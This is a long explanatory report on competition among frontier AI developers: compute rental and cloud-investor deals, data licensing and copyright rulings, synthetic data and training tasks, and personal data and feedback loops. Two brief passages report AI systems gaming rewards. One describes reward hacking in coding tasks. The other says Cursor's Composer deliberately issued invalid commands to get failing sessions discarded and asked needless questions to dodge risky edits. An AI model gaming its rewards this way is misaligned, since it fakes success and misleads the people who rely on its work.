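The calculation also assumes that the two developers can keep raising enough money and that owners will keep renting to them. Long contracts already commit much of the world's capacity. Once the two companies use nearly all AI compute, their use can grow only as fast as the total supply. The whole industry would then have to more than double its capital expenditure every year, from near $1 trillion now, for their compute to keep quadrupling annually. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

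Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the change to come sooner. In an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, he estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI would together take about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and 40–50% of what is added in 2027. New chips do much more work per watt than old ones, so whoever takes the newest chips soon has a large share of all computing power. Patel's percentages are rough spoken estimates, and the gigawatt figures he gives in the same interview imply a share closer to a quarter for 2026.

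Patel bases this forecast on how much developers can earn from their compute. Computing capacity costs about $10–15 million per megawatt a year, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from the same amount. A developer with a weaker model earns less from identical chips, so it can't pay as much for them. If this continues, the developers with the best models will get the most compute, which will help them build the next ones.

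Patel also thinks the process could stall. To use 70% of the world's compute in 2028, the two companies might have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt, and Google, Meta and Amazon might refuse to sell that much at any price. A developer that holds back its best model, for safety or regulatory reasons, also earns less from its chips and is less able to outbid others.

### Renting from a rival

Anthropic's deal with xAI is the clearest case of a frontier developer renting from a competitor. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to train its own models and later became part of SpaceX. In 2026 it agreed to rent the entire site to Anthropic, along with part of the newer Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, roughly half what xAI was using at the end of 2025.

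Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX. SpaceX's prospectus lists the price as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though the contract can end earlier, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. That is $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic spent on all its cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying well above the usual rate. SpaceX has also rented capacity to Google and is still expanding its Colossus 2 data centre.

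The deal is evidence against the idea that owners will keep compute from their competitors. xAI could have used all of those chips in its own frontier laboratory, but it rented them to Anthropic instead. However, Anthropic had to pay a very high price, and the contract can end early, which is a risk for a product used by millions of people. Anthropic was already short of capacity. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, strained the company's systems, and that the company began charging its heaviest business users more.

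This is one reason Anthropic is developing its own data centres. In the filing for its stock market listing, it said the aim was partly "to help reduce our dependence" on cloud providers (Klein, 2026, *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*). OpenAI is developing its own chips. Neither company will be independent soon, because both still rent most of their compute, and Anthropic's lenders rely largely on Google and Broadcom.

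### What a cloud owner gets from a stake in a developer

Microsoft, Amazon and Google have bought stakes in AI developers as well as renting them chips. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered the three companies, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information. Its staff published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The published version often conceals which company wrote or did what.

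The most obvious benefit to a cloud company of investing in an AI developer is a guaranteed customer. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI. Anthropic had received $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google. In return, the developers promised to spend much of the money on their investors' clouds. Anthropic committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google, more than Google had invested. The FTC staff call this circular spending. It limits the investor's risk, because part of the money comes back as revenue and the investor still owns the data centres. One cloud company noted internally that if its partner failed, it could rent the equipment to others or use it itself.

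Some contracts also gave the investor's cloud early or equal access to new models. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a model itself before the partner offered it. The partner's cloud customers therefore had no reason to switch providers to get the newest model.

Information may be worth even more to a company building its own models. The FTC staff found that investors could see confidential financial data and technical details of how their partners developed models. One investor received weekly revenue figures, and another described its partnership as a "crystal ball" showing what computing equipment the industry would need in future. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and one saw its partnership as a stopgap until its own models could compete. Microsoft had especially broad rights. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in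 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

The most serious concern for competition is that a cloud company that owns part of one developer has a reason to favour it when chips are scarce, and to give that developer's competitors less. Small customers did struggle to get chips. In 2023, one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods and couldn't sign long contracts. But a cloud company with no stake in any developer would also prefer large customers who commit for years, so this doesn't prove favouritism. The FTC staff report presented favouritism as a risk to watch and didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, partly dissented from the report (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N.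 Ferguson*).

The developers benefited too. They got larger discounts than some that cloud providers advertised publicly, help from the providers' engineers, and access to business customers who already had cloud accounts. But leaving a provider later could be difficult, because moving enormous datasets to another cloud can be expensive, and software written for one company's chips may need a lot of work before it runs well on another's.

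### Will the market stay open?

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, the AI economists Korinek and Vipra (2024) describe competition between the leading developers as fierce but see reasons why it might not last. Developing a model costs a lot before anyone uses it. If that cost is $1 billion, it comes to $100 per customer for a company with 10 million customers and $1 for a company with a billion. The same model can also do many jobs, so a large developer can spread the cost over many products. They warn that the market could tip, meaning that one company's lead would grow until it served almost everyone. They also worry about vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production, such as chips, cloud computing, models and products, and can use its power at one stage to weaken competitors at the next.

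The first danger is smaller for AI than for ordinary software, because inference for a hundred times as many users takes many more chips. The developer of a popular model can even run short of capacity and lose customers to competitors.

AI developers need plentiful compute to compete at the frontier, but the industry's history so far also suggests that owning it is not enough. OpenAI and Anthropic both started outside the hyperscalers, and by the end of 2025 each was using compute on a scale comparable to Google DeepMind's. Microsoft and Amazon had far more chips than OpenAI or Anthropic but less advanced models of their own. If compute were enough, they would have had much less reason to invest billions in outside developers.

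Competition between clouds has also loosened some of the ties that worried the FTC staff, who had evidence from the companies only up to September 2024. Microsoft was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI has since signed contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon, and it renegotiated its agreement with Microsoft in April 2026. Anthropic uses Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips and sells its models on all three of the largest clouds. A developer with several suppliers can bargain, and a supplier that cut it off would lose billions of dollars in revenue to the others. According to Anthropic, Amazon still wants a larger stake in the company and may invest up to $20 billion more.

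Until 2026, falling prices were another good argument that the market was open. A year-long H100 rental cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024, according to Epoch AI, so small developers could afford more compute each year. But hourly prices for AI chips had risen about 30% by May 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. CNAS found that chip production had become the limit on new data centres and that factories would need years to catch up.

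Higher prices hurt smaller developers more. If prices rise 30%, a company that earns $50 million from a megawatt can pay the increase without much trouble, while a start-up or university on a fixed budget gets about a quarter less computing. So far, compute owners have rented to their strongest competitors, who pay well and sign long contracts. Smaller developers can't do either, so they could lose access even if no owner tries to exclude them.

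## What data do frontier models learn from, and who can obtain it?

A developer that cannot rent enough chips cannot copy them, but it can often copy or buy the data that others use. Frontier developers begin with public web text and code, then add books and licensed archives. Later in training, they use examples from human experts, practice tasks that software can grade, and AI-generated material. Few developers publish how much of each type they use, so prices, contracts and court cases are the best evidence of who can obtain the data.

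### Public web text and code

Most pre-training text comes from the open web. A model learns grammar, facts and many styles of writing from web pages, and programming languages from public code. Developers collect both with crawlers, programs that follow links and copy the pages they reach. A small developer can skip this step, because the non-profit Common Crawl publishes huge archives of web pages for free. The developer still has to remove duplicates, spam and badly written text, which takes skill and some compute.

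Many website owners now try to keep AI crawlers out. They usually use robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. Crawlers can ignore it, so some owners also block their traffic or require visitors to log in. *The Data Wall* (2026), an anonymous overview, reports figures from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, that growth in AI crawling fell from 32% in April 2025 to 4% in July 2025 as more publishers blocked it. Three months of second-hand figures are thin evidence of a lasting change, but publishers have a clear motive to block crawlers, since Anthropic's fetched about 38,000 pages for every visitor that Anthropic sent back.

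### Books and licensed archives

Books give a model long, edited text in which an argument or story develops over hundreds of pages. News archives add dated facts, and forums add ordinary people's questions and answers. Much of this material is under copyright or behind a paywall, so developers increasingly pay for it. Everything-PR (2026), a public relations firm's tracker, lists more than 40 deals between publishers and AI companies. The table combines its largest reported deals with Quartz (2026)'s figure for The New York Times:

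| Seller | Buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | more than $250 million over five years |
| News Corp | Meta | up to $50 million a year for at least three years |
| Reddit | Google | about $60 million a year |
| The New York Times | Amazon | $20–25 million a year |

The companies have not confirmed most of these sums, and some of the payment may not be in cash. OpenAI's payment to News Corp, for example, includes credits for using OpenAI's technology, according to Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements*.

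### What courts have decided about copying

Developers took much of their early material without asking, and copyright owners have sued. In the US, the main defence is fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's permission. Of the four factors judges weigh, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original have mattered most in AI cases.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on copyrighted books, but not collect millions of them from pirate websites. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026. The company will pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Anthropic had also bought and scanned printed books, which Alsup accepted, and this costs far less than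 $3,000 a copy.

Another California judge ruled for Meta the same week, on much narrower grounds. According to Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, the judge thought that such training is usually not fair use, and that Meta won because the authors' lawyers did a poor job.

The first ruling by a US appeals court went against the developer. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had trained a legal search engine on questions that its contractors based on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. In September 2026 the Third Circuit rejected Ross's fair use defence (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) gives the history of the case). The court found that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes to build a direct competitor to Westlaw. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026)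 explains that Ross could have based its questions on ten million free court opinions, but using the headnotes was quicker. The court replied that "ease is not a justification for copying". Ross's system did not generate text, so the decision does not settle the cases about chatbots.

The largest of those may be the case against OpenAI by The New York Times and other publishers. They claim infringement of 10.8 million works, and the US government has filed a brief supporting fair use, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. At the $3,000 per work that Anthropic agreed to pay, OpenAI would owe more than $32 billion, though a court could value a news article very differently from a book. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counts eight new AI copyright suits in November alone.

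German courts have also ruled differently on different facts. A Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics in a form that users could reproduce. An appeals court in Hamburg let LAION, a non-profit that compiles datasets, rely on a legal exception for text and data mining (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026)).

### Do these costs protect the incumbents?

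Licences from News Corp, Reddit and The New York Times at the prices above would cost a developer up to about $135 million a year. Barber and Denain's study of the market for training tasks cites a projection that OpenAI would spend $19 billion on research compute in 2026. The licences would cost less than 1% of that, but almost as much as MiniMax's entire disclosed research compute spending of $141 million. Anthropic's settlement cost about as much as two weeks of its compute in the third quarter of 2026, but it would have bankrupted most start-ups. Ross closed in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, five years before the appeals court ruled.

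Large developers can therefore pay for data much more easily, but they rarely get exclusive access. News Corp licensed its archive to both OpenAI and Meta. Shutterstock, which sells stock images, reportedly earned over $100 million from training deals with five large technology companies and developers. The New York Times is suing OpenAI but lets Amazon train on its articles, as Axios reported in *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025). A general-purpose model can also do without any single archive, because it can learn English or economics from many others. Ross had fewer alternatives in its narrow field, and its defeat benefited the archive's owner rather than a frontier developer.

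Developers that collected data early have some advantages too. They have copies of pages that have since been closed to crawlers, and they gathered much of their text before AI-generated writing spread across the web. Removing a text from a trained model is practically impossible, according to S&P Global's *Are we the data?* (2026), so an old model keeps much of what it learned even if its developer loses the right to make new copies. But old text goes out of date, newcomers can download old web archives, and liability for copying falls on the companies that did it. Higher data costs probably shield rich developers from competition more than they shield early ones.

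If courts in the pending cases rule that training chatbots is fair use, a small developer could train on lawfully obtained text without buying licences. If they reject fair use, the largest companies would owe the most for past copying but would also be best able to pay for future licences.

### When will human text run out?

The supply of human-written text is limited, even for developers with the money and permission to use all of it. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for repeated training on the same text. It projected that, if trends continued, models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. These estimates are uncertain, and an earlier version of the paper expected high-quality text to run out before 2026.

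The formulas for compute and data show how close the limit is. Training on 20 tokens per parameter means that N = D/20, so C = 6 × N × D becomes:

C = 0.3 × D²

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would then use about 41 trillion tokens, and a run would need 54 times as much compute to use all 300 trillion. In practice, developers often train a smaller model on more text, because serving a smaller model to users costs less. At 100 tokens per parameter, the same run would use about 91 trillion tokens, and a run would need only 11 times as much compute to use all 300 trillion.

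The shortage of human text affects the developers with the most compute first. Because the data needed grows with the square root of compute, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about a third as much text. If only human text were available, the leader would eventually have chips it could not use well for pre-training, and smaller developers could catch up. The leaders therefore have a strong reason to look for other kinds of data.

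### Expert examples and gradings

In post-training, people show a model what a good answer looks like. A lawyer might write a contract review for the model to imitate, or a doctor might choose the safer of two pieces of medical advice. Companies such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing recruit these experts for developers. Anyone who can pay can hire experts this way, so their knowledge is hard to monopolise.

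Managing contractors' work is harder than finding contractors. Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that supply them. Several described quality control as the main difficulty, because managers must make sure that contractors check their work and don't just have a chatbot do it. A developer with an experienced data team can gain an advantage here, but competitors can hire the same suppliers or recruit members of that team.

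### Practice tasks with automatic checks

In a practice task, a model works inside an environment, such as a folder of code or a copy of a website, and a grader scores the result. The model might have to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests, or find the cheapest two-bedroom flat on a copy of Airbnb. Developers then adjust the model so that it uses successful strategies more often. These tasks teach it to plan, use tools and correct its mistakes over many steps, a process that finished web pages rarely show.

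Barber and Denain found these typical prices:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–2,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |

SemiAnalysis reports that more than 35 companies sell training environments and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies. At $20,000 each, 500 copies would cost $10 million, which many smaller developers could afford. Several developers can train on the same tasks when sales are non-exclusive.

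Total spending is harder to establish. Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. In *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, the venture capital firm Wing estimated that Anthropic was actually spending only tens of millions of dollars a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments, though Wing expected this to grow rapidly. Even $1 billion would be small compared with the cost of compute.

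Good tasks are scarcer than one might expect from these prices. Models often find ways to score well without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model that has to fix a bug might find the corrected version elsewhere in the project's files and copy it. Task builders have to test a grader many times to close such loopholes. A software company knows its own product's unusual cases better than an outsider, so an AI developer that works with Salesforce or Shopify may get tasks that its competitors cannot easily imitate.

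### How compute becomes data

Developers can use computing power to generate training data, known as synthetic data. A model can rewrite a textbook chapter in several styles, invent new exercises or write out solutions to existing ones. The developer keeps the solutions that pass a check and trains on them. Without a good check, the developer could fill its dataset with the model's mistakes.

One practice task can yield a large amount of material this way. Mechanize, in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assumes that a model attempts each task 64 times and writes 500,000 tokens per attempt, at $15 per million tokens:

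64 × 500,000 = 32 million tokens

32 × $15 = $480

If a developer uses the task in five training runs, the compute costs $2,400, which is more than the price of most tasks. Mechanize sells tasks, so it benefits when developers spend more on them. A developer with its own chips may also pay less than $15 per million tokens. Still, the calculation shows that a collection of tasks is of limited use to a developer that cannot afford the compute to run them.

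A stronger model also gets more out of each task. If it has a probability p of success on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, while a model that succeeds 0.2% of the time has a 12% chance. The weaker model would need about 650 attempts to reach 73%, at a cost of roughly $4,900, compared with $480 for 64 attempts. If every attempt fails, the developer learns nothing about which strategy works. A lead in models and compute can therefore make new training data cheaper, though a weaker developer can sometimes avoid the extra cost by training on a stronger model's outputs.

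Compute can replace only some kinds of data. This substitution works best in mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer. SemiAnalysis reports much weaker early gains where success was harder to define. Somebody also has to observe facts such as yesterday's election result or how a group of patients responded to a new drug, which more computation cannot reveal. Mechanize argues that compute and tasks are complements, so spending heavily on one while neglecting the other wastes most of the money. For general-purpose models, a lead in compute can partly make up for a shortage of human text, but developers still need people to design tasks and observe the world.

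### Where personal information enters

Little of this material is bulk personal data, such as purchase histories, location records or medical files. A bug in a public program or an imitation travel website contains few facts about anyone's life. Public web pages do contain names, biographies and opinions, and forums contain much more intimate material. Reddit expected to earn more than $66 million in 2024 from licensing its users' posts and other content, according to The Information.

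Conversations with chatbots are a more direct source. OpenAI and Anthropic train on consumers' prompts and the models' replies unless users opt out, according to S&P Global's March 2026 review of their terms. This can apply to paying subscribers too. LinkedIn began using members' posts for training by default in November 2025. Businesses have more bargaining power. In S&P Global's survey, 40% of multinational companies used contracts to limit how suppliers could collect data and train on it, compared with 27% of local and national firms.

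These conversations may help developers improve their products, but they were not necessary for reaching the frontier. Anthropic was already one of the leading developers when it began training on consumers' chats by default in late 2025.

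## Does holding personal data give large companies a lasting lead?

Personal data, meaning information about identifiable people, contributed little to the first frontier models, but some of the largest technology firms built their businesses on it. Google uses it to choose search results, and Meta to choose advertisements. If this data also improves their AI products, and better products bring in more users and more data, their lead could keep growing.

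### How platforms collect personal data

Most personal data is a by-product of free services, which record what people do, such as typing searches, posting photographs and asking for directions. A login connects the records from one person's phone and laptop over many years. Omidyar Network (2020), a philanthropic organisation, called Google's location data from Android phones and Google Maps a key barrier to entry in advertising.

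Platforms also track what people do on other websites. Many sites include a small piece of code from Meta or Google that sends the platform data on visits and purchases, usually because the site's owner wants to measure how well its advertising works.

Default settings bring a service users who never actively chose it. Google spends about $26 billion a year to be the preset search engine on browsers and phones (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026, *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*). Acquisitions can add hundreds of millions of users at once. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it could not reliably match accounts on the two services. In 2016 it announced that it would link the accounts, and the Commission fined it €110 million for giving misleading information.

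### The data feedback loop

Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, sets out how data could make a lead grow:

1. People use a product, and the company records what they do.
2. The company uses these records to improve the product.
3. The better product attracts new customers, or existing customers use it more.
4. The extra use produces more data, and the cycle repeats.

Sometimes one customer's data improves the product for everyone, which Hagiu calls across-user learning. A navigation app does this when it detects a traffic jam from some drivers' phones and reroutes others. Within-user learning improves the product only for the person the data came from, as when a music service learns someone's taste. This helps a company keep its customers but does much less to attract new ones, who have no history with it.

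The loop protects a leader only under demanding conditions. More data has to keep improving the product. If a thousand users are enough to make it nearly perfect, any competitor with a thousand users has caught up. What the company learns from some customers has to help others. Competitors must also be unable to buy, generate or do without the same information. In the economic model in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023), customers' expectations matter too, since people may avoid a product they expect to fall behind.

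Hagiu and Wright argue in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* that executives and investors usually overestimate the advantage that data gives a company. A product with less data behind it may be slightly worse, but people can still use it and may prefer it for other reasons. A messaging app, by contrast, is nearly useless if none of your friends are on it, however good the software is.

### How much does data help a search engine?

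Search is the best-studied case. Google handles about 90% of the world's web searches, and every click gives it evidence about which result people wanted. Allcott and colleagues measured how much this data improves search results and how much users care about the improvement.

For the first part, they took 43,991 search terms that were new to Microsoft's Bing and followed them for a year. They measured how often people clicked the top result, and counted only the changes that came from Bing putting a different result on top. This formula fitted the data well:

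r = a + b × (n¹⁻ᶿ − 1)/(1 − θ)

Here r is the share of searches in which someone clicks the top result, n is the number of earlier searches for the same term, and a is the starting rate. They estimated b at 0.0056 and θ at 0.946. With these values, going from 1 to 100 earlier searches raises the click rate by about 2.9 percentage points. The next 100 add about 0.5 points, and after 10,000 searches another 100 add less than 0.01 points. They estimated that access to all of Google's data would raise Bing's average click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

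For the second part, the researchers recruited 2,354 desktop users and recorded their searches through a browser extension. Only 1.2% of Google users picked Bing when asked to choose a search engine, but 58% of those offered $10 switched to Bing for two weeks. A third of those who switched then kept it without further payment. Showing some participants Bing's results in reverse order reduced its share by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop could be chance, though the true effect could be as large as 9 points.

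Combining the two parts, the researchers predict that sharing Google's click data would leave its share of US desktop search unchanged at 88.9%. If users paid attention, could switch without effort and knew how good Bing was, Google's share would fall to about 76%. Habit and unfamiliarity with Bing therefore seem to protect Google much more than its data does. The researchers call their estimate of the value of data more speculative than their other findings. Three of the five have worked at Microsoft Research, one has consulted for Google in litigation, and Microsoft supplied the search records.

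Data matters more for a very small search engine. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, worked with the German search company Cliqz. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and reran the same searches with between 0.1% and 100% of its data. People rated the results without knowing which search engine had produced them. For common searches, quality stopped improving at about 20% of Cliqz's data, and Cliqz did about as well as Google. For rare searches, which made up 74% of the traffic, Cliqz's results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when it used all its data.

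The two findings are compatible. Bing has already received most searches many times, so Google's data would add little, whereas Cliqz received a typical rare search about once a week. But the Cliqz experiment did not test whether better results would have attracted more users, or whether more data would have let Cliqz match Google.

An entrant can also build up its own data. Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, studied a Chinese company that used the leading search engine's suggestions to complete what people were typing. For 108 days, the company switched these suggestions off for some of its 2.3 million users. Their clicks on suggestions were 8–9% lower in the first three weeks but only about 4% lower in the last few weeks. The gap shrank most for searches where the company had gathered its own data, so relying on the leader had probably slowed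 its progress.

### Does the data need to be personal?

Most of these gains came from counts of searches and clicks, which need not identify anyone. The evidence on personal data is mixed. Lei and colleagues cite a study that found no change in how often people clicked when search engines began deleting individual records after 90 days. They also cite an experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese shopping company, in which people bought less when product recommendations stopped using their personal data. *The Editor vs. the Algorithm* reports that an algorithm with enough personal data outperformed a human editor on a news website, but that the benefit of adding more data soon shrank.

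Personal data helps Meta sell advertisements. Another experiment that Lei and colleagues cite found that advertisers on Meta paid more to win each customer when they lost data from other websites. Those sales give Meta more money to spend on chips, even if the data does little to improve its frontier models.

### Can language models learn from their users?

Chats are harder to learn from than clicks because users rarely mark an answer as right or wrong, but their next message often hints at whether it was good. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 27% of users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT, were attempts to get a better answer by giving feedback.

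Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a simple way to use these clues. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a whole sentence, and complains. The researchers show the model the complaint and calculate how likely it now considers each token of the original answer:

signal = log(probability after seeing the complaint ÷ probability before)

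A negative signal means that the token looks worse in hindsight, so training makes it less likely. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 14,000 WildChat conversations:

| Test | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | 49.3 | 51.9 |
| Following precise instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| Hard maths and coding requests | 14.0 | 15.5 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 |
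| Knowledge and reasoning | 62.5 | 63.3 |

Most of these gains are small, and a smaller model in the same study got slightly worse at maths and coding. But 14,000 conversations are a tiny fraction of what a popular chatbot collects, and no public study shows how far the gains would continue with billions of them.

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used feedback from simulated users to raise a small model's average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8. The simulated users pointed out which step was wrong. The researchers simulated them because they had no public collection of real conversations about hard reasoning problems. The result is weak evidence for the value of real users, since a developer without any could do the same.

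The best evidence from a live product comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor with its own AI model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the company's training process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor gathers billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, retrains the model, tests it and releases the new version, all in about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

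Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward system. Cursor had been discarding sessions in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail. Later it avoided risky edits by asking the user unnecessary questions. Cursor fixed both problems, but they show that a company needs skilled engineers as well as users to benefit from this data. The figures for the gains also come from Cursor itself.

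### Who trains on users' chats?

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI all collect conversations to improve their responses, according to *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026). The table draws on OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a policy notice from Microsoft's programming platform GitHub, and Google's privacy notice as quoted by ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents.

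| Service | Policy for individual users |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Trains on conversations unless the user opts out |
| Claude | Trains on chats and coding sessions if the user's setting allows it, and keeps the data for five years |
| Gemini | Trains on chats while the "Keep Activity" setting is on |
| GitHub Copilot | Since April 2026, trains on prompts, code and reactions unless the user opts out |

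Anthropic says that users can "opt in", but James includes Claude in a guide to opting out.

AI developers mostly exclude business customers' data from training. GitHub does this for its business plans, and Anthropic does it for its plans for companies, governments and schools. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from business customers or from outside software that uses its models. Much of the most valuable professional work therefore never becomes training data, so a count of users overstates what a developer can learn from them.

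GitHub reports that training Copilot on the sessions of Microsoft employees led programmers to accept more of its suggestions, but gives no figures. A large employer may be able to get useful data from its own staff without collecting any from the public.

### Do the companies with the most data lead?

Meta's experience suggests that personal data is not decisive in AI. More than three billion people use its apps every day, but its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025, and it soon reorganised its AI teams. It also paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, whose main business was preparing training data with human workers, so users' posts had evidently not given Meta all the data it needed. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier without owning a social network or a search engine.

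Google is a harder case because it has both personal data and leading models. It also has its own chips, huge profits and one of the oldest AI research groups, so its success does not show how much the personal data contributed.

BloombergGPT is a test of whether a large private archive can make up for a model's smaller size. Bloomberg trained the model, which has 50 billion parameters, in 2023 on 363 billion tokens of financial text from its archives and 345 billion tokens of general text. It beat other models of similar size on financial tasks. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues found that GPT-4, a much larger general-purpose model, did better on most of the financial tasks they compared. On one set of questions about company reports, GPT-4 answered about 76% correctly and BloombergGPT about 43%.

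Bloomberg's archive was not enough to keep the company's own model ahead, though it is still valuable because a general model can look things up in it. The archive consisted mainly of business documents, so Bloomberg's case is evidence about exclusive data in general rather than personal data.

### Will usage data matter more in future?

All these examples come from a period when developers relied mainly on pre-training. Usage data (records of how people use a product) may matter more now that post-training drives more of the progress. The argument is strongest for coding agents, because programmers show whether the model's code was useful when they keep, change or delete it. This feedback may get clearer as agents take on longer jobs, since users will judge finished work instead of single edits, but it will also arrive less often, as Jackson and colleagues point out.

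Cursor's history suggests that usage data can help newcomers. The company built Composer 2.5 on the open weights of Kimi, a Chinese model, and Composer 2.5 ranked third on an index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor needed a popular editor to collect usage data, but it did not need decades of personal records or its own frontier model. It has not disclosed all its training data, so it is unclear from the ranking how much its users' data helped. If the feedback loop is strong, it will favour the company with the most popular coding tool, which may not be the one with the most personal data.

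Personal assistants offer the established platforms a better opportunity. An assistant that can already read someone's email and calendar is useful from the first day, and Google holds both for a huge number of people. According to ConductAtlas, Google's privacy notice has said since March 2026 that Gemini can use data from connected Google apps to personalise its answers and to improve Google's services, including by training AI models.

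The same notice covers chats that people import from other companies' assistants. If users can take their chat history with them, an assistant's knowledge of their habits gives them less reason to stay with it. Google benefits when this helps it attract users from ChatGPT, but it could lose users in the same way if rivals offer a similar import feature and people give those rivals access to their Google accounts.

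### The dispute in competition law

People who want stronger enforcement argue that a large company's data can keep competitors from getting started. Klein and colleagues describe a model in which a leader with more data can cheaply copy any improvement that a smaller company makes. Investors expect this and do not fund the smaller company, so the leader also has less reason to innovate. Klein and colleagues conclude that making large search engines share data is necessary for more competition, but probably not sufficient.

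Some supporters of this argument have an interest in it. Microsoft, which owns Bing and would gain from limits on Google, told the European Commission that the amount of data needed for a good search engine was a significant barrier to entry. Omidyar Network, which argued for a US case against Google, funds work on curbing the power of large technology firms. The German finance ministry funded the Cliqz study, and Cliqz would have gained from a duty to share data.

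Google argues that extra data soon stops helping and that users can easily go elsewhere. *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (Abbott, 2026) takes a similar view of generative AI, arguing that developers can license data, generate it or specialise, and that companies will invest less in collecting and cleaning data if they have to share it. Abbott wants enforcers to act against specific abuses, such as exclusive contracts that shut out competitors, rather than against companies simply for holding data. His essay summarises an article first published as a working paper by the Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours free markets. Hagiu and Wright, in *Data-enabled learning*, also warn that forced sharing can hurt customers. Their article was published by Oxera, an economics consultancy that advises companies in competition cases, and Wright is an Oxera associate.

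Abbott's main evidence is that the gap between the best closed and open-weight models on some tests shrank from 8.0% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. This shows that exclusive data had not kept competitors far behind. But some may have caught up by training on the leaders' outputs, and the figures are nearly two years old.

For search, where a US court has ordered Google to share some of its data, the evidence partly supports both sides. Small competitors would produce better results with the shared data, but perhaps few users would switch to them. For frontier models, the evidence so far fits Abbott's view of data better. That evidence does not settle whether large firms have too much power over compute, which he accepts is expensive.

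### How privacy law affects competition

Privacy law can burden small companies more than large ones. Both have to pay lawyers, keep records and ask for consent, but a large company can spread the cost over many more customers. People may also consent more readily to a service they use every day than to a company they have never heard of.

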